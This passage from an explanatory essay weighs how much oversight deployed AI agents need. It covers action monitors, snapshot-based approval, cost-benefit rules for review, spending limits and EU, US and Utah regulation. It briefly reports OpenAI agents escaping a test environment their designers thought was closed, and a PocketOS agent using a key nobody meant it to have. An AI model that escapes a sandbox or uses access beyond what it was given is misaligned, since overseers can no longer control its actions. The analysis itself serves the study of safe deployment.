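Another remedy is to review only risky actions. If 7.2% of actions leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's example, the monitor has 72,000 to examine instead of a million. Suppose all 100 harmful actions are among them. The monitor still catches 95 but raises only about 719 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in nine is genuine. The gain depends on harmful actions being among those reviewed, because the monitor does not check actions inside the sandbox. The organisation also has to set up the sandbox and adjust it whenever the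 agent needs a new tool.

The alarm can also go to the agent instead of a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent can then try again without interrupting the user. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. But an agent that persists with a wrong approach also gets several more attempts, so the software returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

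When an action can be undone, a monitor can judge it by what it did instead of guessing from its wording. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shall We Approve?* of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code in another that has a badly written build script. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

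A system called Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the agent's command there without network access and records what changed. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless twins, but the same reviewer blocked 62% of them when it could not see the effects. The comparison with auto mode needs some caution, because the researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier and wrote the dangerous tasks themselves. The gap was smaller on a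 separate set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

Running commands in the snapshot added only about half a second to each approved command, and model charges rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. But someone has to judge the changes before they become permanent. In a rival system, the agent saw a summary of its changes and could undo them, but 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

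Restoring a snapshot can't undo an email or a payment. The shop could get some of the same benefit by holding each refund for a day, so that staff could check the alarms and cancel bad refunds before the money leaves. Every honest customer would then wait an extra day, though nobody had questioned most of their refunds. Holding only large or flagged refunds would avoid most of this delay, but any small bad refund that the monitor missed would go out at once.

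## When is it reasonable to release an agent and leave it alone?

One reason to leave an agent alone is that checking it can do more harm, such as delaying refunds, than the mistakes that checking prevents.

### Review can use up the time an agent saves

Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to settle a complaint herself. If she reviews the agent's decision instead, she spends four minutes on it and has to redo one complaint in ten from the start. The agent then saves her

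6 − 4 − (0.1 × 6) = 1.4 minutes

per complaint. Most of the time it could have saved has gone into checking it.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for using the least oversight that is sufficient, because a reviewer who rechecks reliable work has less time for fragile work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same developers.

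Review used up only part of the saving there, since output per developer still doubled as software took over much of the reviewing. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. This at least makes light oversight a deliberate choice rather than something a company may drift into when its reviewers are overworked.

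### A rule for when to review

Let p be the chance that a run ends in a harmful failure, d the share of such failures that oversight catches in time, and L the loss when nobody catches one. Let c be the cost of overseeing the run, including delay and any good work that the reviewer stops by mistake. Oversight pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones. Her time costs 2 dollars a run and the delay another 2, so c is 4 dollars. If a failure would cost 50,000 dollars, the review is worth

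0.001 × 0.6 × 50,000 = 30 dollars

a run, and the organisation should pay for it. If a failure would cost 500 dollars, the same review is worth only 30 cents. The break-even loss is 4 / (0.001 × 0.6), or about 6,700 dollars.

If refunds are capped at 50 dollars, reviewing every payment would save money only if more than 13% of payments were wrong (4 / (0.6 × 50) ≈ 0.13), and a shop should switch off an agent with an error rate that high.

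The best choice under the rule changes abruptly around the break-even point. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in her ability or the AI's can change which option is best.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a reason to review only some actions. In its model, unreviewed mistakes spread, as when a false note about one refund misleads the agent about the next. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

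T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If c is 4 dollars, h is 1.20 dollars and β is 1.5, the cheapest share to leave alone is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh) = 2.80 / 3.60 ≈ 0.78

so the shop would review about 22% of actions. But it would gain little from finding this share exactly. The expected cost is 2.91 dollars per action at the optimum, 3.00 with no review at all and 4.00 with review of everything. The model is conceptual, with no estimate of β from real agents, and it assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

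### Better models and the failures that remain

Better models are less likely to make mistakes, so a firm that builds an elaborate supervision system today may find that next year's model doesn't need it. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs made this kind of argument when he doubted that people could do much better than the company's vending agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25%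 of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that public models are progressing fast and that their progress is getting harder to measure. More capable models aren't necessarily more consistent, since consistency hardly changed in the Princeton tests while accuracy rose.

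Some of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks still succeeded because people intervened. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Without that help, many of those tasks would presumably have failed or stalled.

Whether that rules out unattended use depends on how easy the failures are to notice. Code that doesn't run wastes some computing time, and the researcher finds out when she tries it, but a wrong result that looks right can mislead her for months. Suppose that every task not among the unaided successes would fail without help, and that one in five of those failures would look like a success.

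| Work | Completed unaided | Apparent successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 5% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 19% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% | 38% |

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real figure surely differs between kinds of work. An agent that overlooks a fault in a training run may leave no sign of its mistake, while faulty serving code often fails as soon as it runs. The task with the 79% success rate could therefore need more checking than the table suggests.

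The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate falls. A researcher who handed over ten tasks a week in March and forty in October would go from about 8 failures a week to about 22. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and that in interviews researchers still criticised the agents' judgement.

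For research tasks like these, the figures support letting an agent work alone on a draft that somebody will examine, but not using its output unchecked.

### Limits in place of watching

A built-in limit reduces L without a reviewer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that routine work should proceed without review while it stays within limits the designers have declared in advance. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains would have been one such limit.

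A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If customers discover a phrase that always gets a refund, an agent that can refund up to 50 dollars per complaint and handles 400 complaints a day could lose 20,000 dollars daily. A second limit of 2,000 dollars a day would stop it after 40 full refunds. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes something similar: the software that coordinates the agents brings in a person when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual.

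Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching an agent, the checking moves into permissions, records, stopping points and arrangements for repair, which somebody has to build. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Tool controls were clearly visible in 40 documents and monitoring records in 37, but checkpoint placement was clear in only 6, a means of recovery in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1.

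Companies may have unpublished controls, and Shi and DiFranzo don't claim otherwise. But they deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so ordinary product pages are probably less informative. A shop that plans to rely on a purchased agent's built-in limits should test them itself, for example by trying to make the refund tool pay 51 dollars.

### Leaving a tested agent unchanged

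An organisation that stops altering an agent also stops introducing faults. Suppose a shop makes 20 changes a year, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in the year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

This happened to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. In Pan and colleagues' study, the teams that keep an old model running beside its replacement come close to acting on this view. Freezing the agent also makes p easier to know, because test results from January still describe the agent running in June.

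An agent is frozen only if its model version is fixed and its memory resets between customers. Even then, its surroundings can cause drift, and the supplier can withdraw the model.

This is also an argument against changing an agent, not against monitoring it. The shop could check the agent's payments every night without changing the agent. It could save minor improvements for a few well-tested releases a year and make an immediate change only when the records showed a serious fault.

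### Reviewers who catch almost nothing

A reviewer who approves nearly everything has a d close to zero. For a run that could lose $50,000, a review is worth $6.80 at the average refusal rate of Anthropic's paid testers, but only $2.50 at their rate of about 5% late in a session. If a review costs $4, one from a tired reviewer costs more than it is worth.

A reviewer can also make the agent more dangerous. Suppose the owner raises the refund ceiling from $50 to $500 because "a person checks every payment". If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, every wrong refund is for the full amount, and the reviewer catches 5% of the wrong ones, the expected loss per refund rises from 5 cents to about 48 cents. This is a small example of what Green criticizes, that nominal oversight makes a bad system seem acceptable.

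A low catch rate is a reason to drop that particular review, but a different one might still work. Shi and DiFranzo would put checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the person who delegated them. A manager who sees five large refunds a day may do much better than a tester on her fiftieth prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that nearly all the research it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, so findings about how well people check simple suggestions may not apply to these agents.

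### Where the rule gives bad advice

An organisation rarely knows p. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate of the shop's agent could be 1% or one in 10,000. If the agent could lose 5,000 dollars and d is 0.6, a review is worth 30 dollars at the first rate and 30 cents at the second, so the same test record could justify either reviewing the agent's work or leaving it alone. If the shop leaves the agent entirely alone, it will never find out which decision was right. It can learn more by reviewing a random sample of live cases, even if most of those reviews cost more than they save.

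The rule also works with averages, which are a poor guide to losses that an organisation can't recover from. Suppose a small firm would go bankrupt if it lost 50,000 dollars. Over 1,000 unwatched runs with p at 0.001, the chance of at least one such loss is about 63%. If a reviewer catches 60% of failures, the chance is still

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.4)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Under the rule, the reviewer is justified because she is worth 30 dollars a run and costs 4, but a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy is hardly acceptable. The firm needs a separate backup, a strict limit, or no agent in that job. A backup doesn't help with harms that can't be reversed, such as publishing a customer's medical records.

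When a failure would harm other people, the owner tends to make a different error, which is to count only their own loss. If a failure costs the owner 500 dollars and strangers another 10,000, a review is worth 30 cents to the owner and 6.30 dollars to everyone together. If the review costs 4 dollars, the owner skips it even though it ought to happen. The car rental customers who found no record of their bookings had no say in PocketOS's choice of token. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The passenger may have no notice and no way to get the mistake corrected, even if the operator has a complete record.

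Open-source software shows how this works when little is at stake. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined low-quality AI-generated changes that maintainers had flagged. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. People who submit such changes without reading them lose almost nothing, so from their own point of view reviewing is never worth the effort, and the maintainers end up doing it for them.

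*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will behave in much the same way. In its theoretical model, automation keeps getting cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive, until some checks that people could still do are no longer worth their cost. Firms then deploy unchecked work, and hidden risks accumulate. Making owners pay for harm to others would bring their cost-benefit calculations closer to society's, but only for failures that somebody can trace.

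### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that some agents should not be built. They describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue, as the refund agent does. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

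Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing, then sorted the benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They argue that many risks grow as people give up control. Errors compound over several steps, and individually safe actions can combine into harmful ones. Human-made guardrails cover only what people anticipated, and an agent that writes its own code can create processes outside them. Agents can also become more useful as they gain autonomy, but the paper identifies many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in full autonomy. It closes with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

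Mitchell and colleagues argue that even an artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control. They are responding to supporters of full autonomy, who say it could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and to supporters of artificial general intelligence, who hope it will solve hunger and climate change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives their position some support by treating autonomy as a design choice separate from capability.

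The paper's definition of full autonomy is a harder problem. In its list of levels, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, even one in a locked sandbox with a programmer approving every command. The refund agent would not count even if nobody had checked it for a year. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints. That definition is better, but it doesn't specify how firm the constraints have to be.

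The claim about benefits is also out of date. Coding agents that write and run their own code now finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, though mostly inside sandboxes. A finding that risk rises with autonomy doesn't settle how much autonomy to allow, because supervision has drawbacks too and people miss most of the dangerous commands in a long series. Under the cost rule, human review would also be justified in the missile example, because the possible loss was enormous and the people involved had independent evidence and knew how to use it.

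The point about guardrails has the strongest support. OpenAI's agents found ways out of a test environment that their designers thought was closed, and the agent at PocketOS used a key that nobody had meant it to have. A limit can replace monitoring only if the agent can't get around it, which is much easier to establish for a refund tool with one function than for an agent that can write any program.

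### Conditions for leaving an agent alone

There is a good case for leaving an agent alone when p is small and well known, L is small for everyone, and mistakes become apparent without a reviewer. Four features of a job make these conditions more likely.

| Condition | Why it helps | Refunds under 50 dollars | Repairs to a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Tests can cover most of what the agent will meet | Yes | No, faults vary too much |
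| Stable surroundings | The test results stay valid | Mostly, until fraudsters adapt | No, the software keeps changing |
| Reversible actions | Each mistake costs less | Largely, since the shop can absorb a bad payment | Only with a separate backup |
| Quick and visible errors | Someone can stop a repeated mistake early | Yes, if software checks the payments | For an outage, but not for a few altered records |

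Reid and colleagues similarly argue that agents are strong in software engineering because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. They think agents struggle most in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work, and in long-range planning, where an early error affects every later step. An unattended agent can still be suitable for a broad task if it works on a copy and somebody examines the result before using it.

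How quickly people notice an agent's errors can matter more than how often it makes them. Suppose the refund agent handles 400 complaints a day and wrongly pays 50 dollars in 2% of them. That costs the shop 400 dollars a day, or 36,000 dollars if it takes 90 days to notice. Halving the error rate would save less than noticing within the first week.

A shop could reasonably let its agent pay small refunds on its own, with fixed limits on each payment and on the daily total, and let customers who are refused appeal to a person. Software could compare the payments with the order records every night and switch the agent off if they didn't match. This is still a form of oversight, but it costs very little to run and needs a person only when something is wrong.

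## What do laws require after an agent is released?

A shop that lets its agent pay small refunds and checks the payments only once a night probably breaks no AI law in Europe or the United States. If the shop also used an agent to choose its staff, European law would soon require it to have a trained person oversee the agent, keep the agent's logs, and suspend the agent if it seemed dangerous. Most of the rules depend on what people use an agent for or who built its model, and few depend on how freely the agent acts.

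### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no category for agents. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring and managing workers, marking exams, deciding who gets credit or public benefits, and running critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk. A system for a listed use can be excluded from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

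Neither the refund agent nor a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database is on the list. Luna, which hired and dismissed staff at Andon's San Francisco shop, would be high-risk if it did the same job in Stockholm.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. VdA, another law firm, says the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a hiring agent, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

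According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include the articles on human oversight and users' duties. The article on monitoring after sale is in a different chapter, but it can have little effect until the delayed sections apply, because they contain the rule that defines high-risk systems.

The maker of a system that talks directly to people must ensure they know they are dealing with AI, a duty that does apply to the refund agent. The *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty.

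### Watching a high-risk agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, except that two people must usually confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. An employer could therefore use supervision by interruption if that suited the risk.

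Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the maker and the authorities. Under Article 72, the maker must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

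One-time deployment would be illegal for an agent like Luna managing a shop in Stockholm in 2028. If the agent forgot its own policy on lateness before dismissing someone, the person in charge could find this in the logs and reverse the dismissal. Once told, the maker would have to consider whether the same fault affects its other customers.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The maker of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the EU AI Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For hiring and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, the maker carries out the assessment itself, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

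It isn't clear how the definition applies to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model. If the new model judges job applicants differently, the change may well affect compliance. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, provided the maker determined the changes in advance and documented them. That would be hard for an agent's memory, since nobody can list beforehand what the agent will write there.

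An employer that substantially modifies a hiring agent also takes on the maker's duties. A cautious employer may therefore watch the agent closely but leave its instructions alone, even when they need fixing. The incentive to avoid changes is even stronger for older systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption seems poorly suited to agents, whose behavior can drift without any change of design.

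### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, when it submits the device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out those changes without a new application. For AI devices, the FDA's guidance asks for a description of the changes, the method for building and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

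Suppose a company sells software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in phone photographs. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on pictures from new phones and release each version only if it finds at least 95% of the melanomas in a fresh test set. A version that also prescribes treatment would need a new application, because treatment is a different use.

How much the plan protects patients depends on the details of the test. If each version may be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, five updates can take the detection rate from 95% to 90% while every one of them passes. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the original version, prevents this. Luck is harder to exclude. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries 20 independent bad versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

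1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so the plan should also say what happens after a failed test.

Such plans fit an agent less well when it runs on another company's language model. The agent's maker may not know what the model's next version will change, so it can hardly describe the change in advance. It could still commit to a fixed set of tests that any new version must pass, but the FDA also expects the plan to describe specific changes.

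### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a scheme that reduces supervision while the task stays the same. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients give their medical history, upload photographs of their faces and check in weekly, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

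Utah's licensing rules would normally forbid this, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes them for this product only. Every party must sign any change to the company's plan. The company may not disclaim liability for harm, and it sends the state monthly reports.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. The last column below gives the highest plausible rate of harmful prescriptions, at 95% confidence, if physicians had found none by the end of that stage.

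| Patients | Physician's review | Rate a clean record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | 0.5% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A 3% error rate would be alarming for a drug that can injure someone with one dose. It may be tolerable for a skin cream in the second stage, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. The case for the first reduction in oversight therefore depends more on how easily physicians can correct a mistake than on a hundred prescriptions without errors.

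Nolla has evidence beyond those hundred patients. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, clinicians would disagree with about four recommendations in the first hundred cases. Some of those disagreements would only reflect a preference between two suitable creams, so the state needs to decide in advance which kinds count as failures.

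Agreement is also weak evidence if the physician sees the AI's choice first. It would be better if physicians recorded their own choice before looking, at least for some patients. Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the state should have someone outside the company check some cases.

Acne treatments often take two or three months to work. If a hundred people sign up in the first fortnight, the first stage could end before anyone knows whether their skin has improved. A minimum follow-up period would fix this, and the weekly check-ins would supply the data.

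A total of 100 patients can also include too few who receive a particular treatment to test it well. If only 12 receive a particular cream, seeing no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, handles this better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones are randomly selected for review.

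The second reduction, from checking everyone to checking a sample, needs stronger evidence because most mistakes will then reach patients without any physician noticing. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% are harmful, and a physician checks 20. The physician has about an 18% chance of finding at least one harmful prescription that week. Over 12 weeks the chance rises to 91%, but by then about 24 patients have had a harmful prescription and the physician has probably seen two or three of them. Before sampling begins, the state should want the failure rate to be low in each treatment and patient group, and it should want patients' complaints to have revealed the mistakes that physicians found.

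A sensible scheme also needs a way to reduce an AI's authority after granting it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes tying that authority to evidence from the place where the AI works, and reducing or suspending it when the supporting conditions fail. The proposal has not been shown to make care safer. For Nolla, a new version of the model would be a good reason to return temporarily to approving every prescription. Neither ASCO AI in Oncology nor KSL reports an error rate that would delay or reverse a stage.

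Staged schemes don't always advance on schedule. In November, ten months after Doctronic signed its agreement, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request. In April, the state medical board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

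### Which kinds of review count

A Utah draft law of 24 November would give the reductions legal significance. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect. It wouldn't be enough to check a sample, check afterwards, or let the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. Review by a clinician with too little time or information wouldn't count either.

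Nolla's second and third stages would fail this definition. The draft wouldn't ban them, but systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. Those who control such a system, including its developer, would also face malpractice claims as health care providers. The draft is stricter than the AI Act about what a reviewer must do, and it takes account of the evidence that hurried reviewers miss most dangerous actions. But the draft would also make it hard for a very reliable prescribing system to move beyond its pilot.

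### Duties on the companies that build models

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report such incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

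A shorter reporting deadline helps only after a developer has found the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. A 72-hour limit counted from that date would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to the agency. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. California's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't include a break-in at a statistics portal. A report to California also need not reach the victim.

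Audits could find problems that a developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report. But an auditor who examines the company that developed the shop's model won't learn whether the shop's refund tool has a limit.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Main duty after release | Does it reach the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Oversee it, monitor it and keep logs | No |
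| AI Act, Article 72 | Maker of a high-risk system | Track its performance | No |
| FDA change plan | Maker of a medical device | Keep changes within the plan | No |
| California and New York | Large model developer | Report critical incidents | Only through its model |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Large model developer | Undergo an annual audit | Only through its model |

### Guidance for everyone else

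For an agent like the shop's, governments mostly offer advice. Singapore's 2026 framework, which is specifically about agents, covers limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. It is voluntary, but organisations are still legally responsible for what their agents do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes voluntary guidance. In its 2023 risk management framework, NIST asks organisations to plan how they will monitor a system after release, let people appeal its decisions, respond to incidents and switch the system off. Its 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* is mainly about the difficulties of monitoring and sets no standard that an organisation could simply adopt.

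Ordinary law can still make a business pay for its agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer received about 800 Canadian dollars, far less than it would cost to have someone read every conversation.
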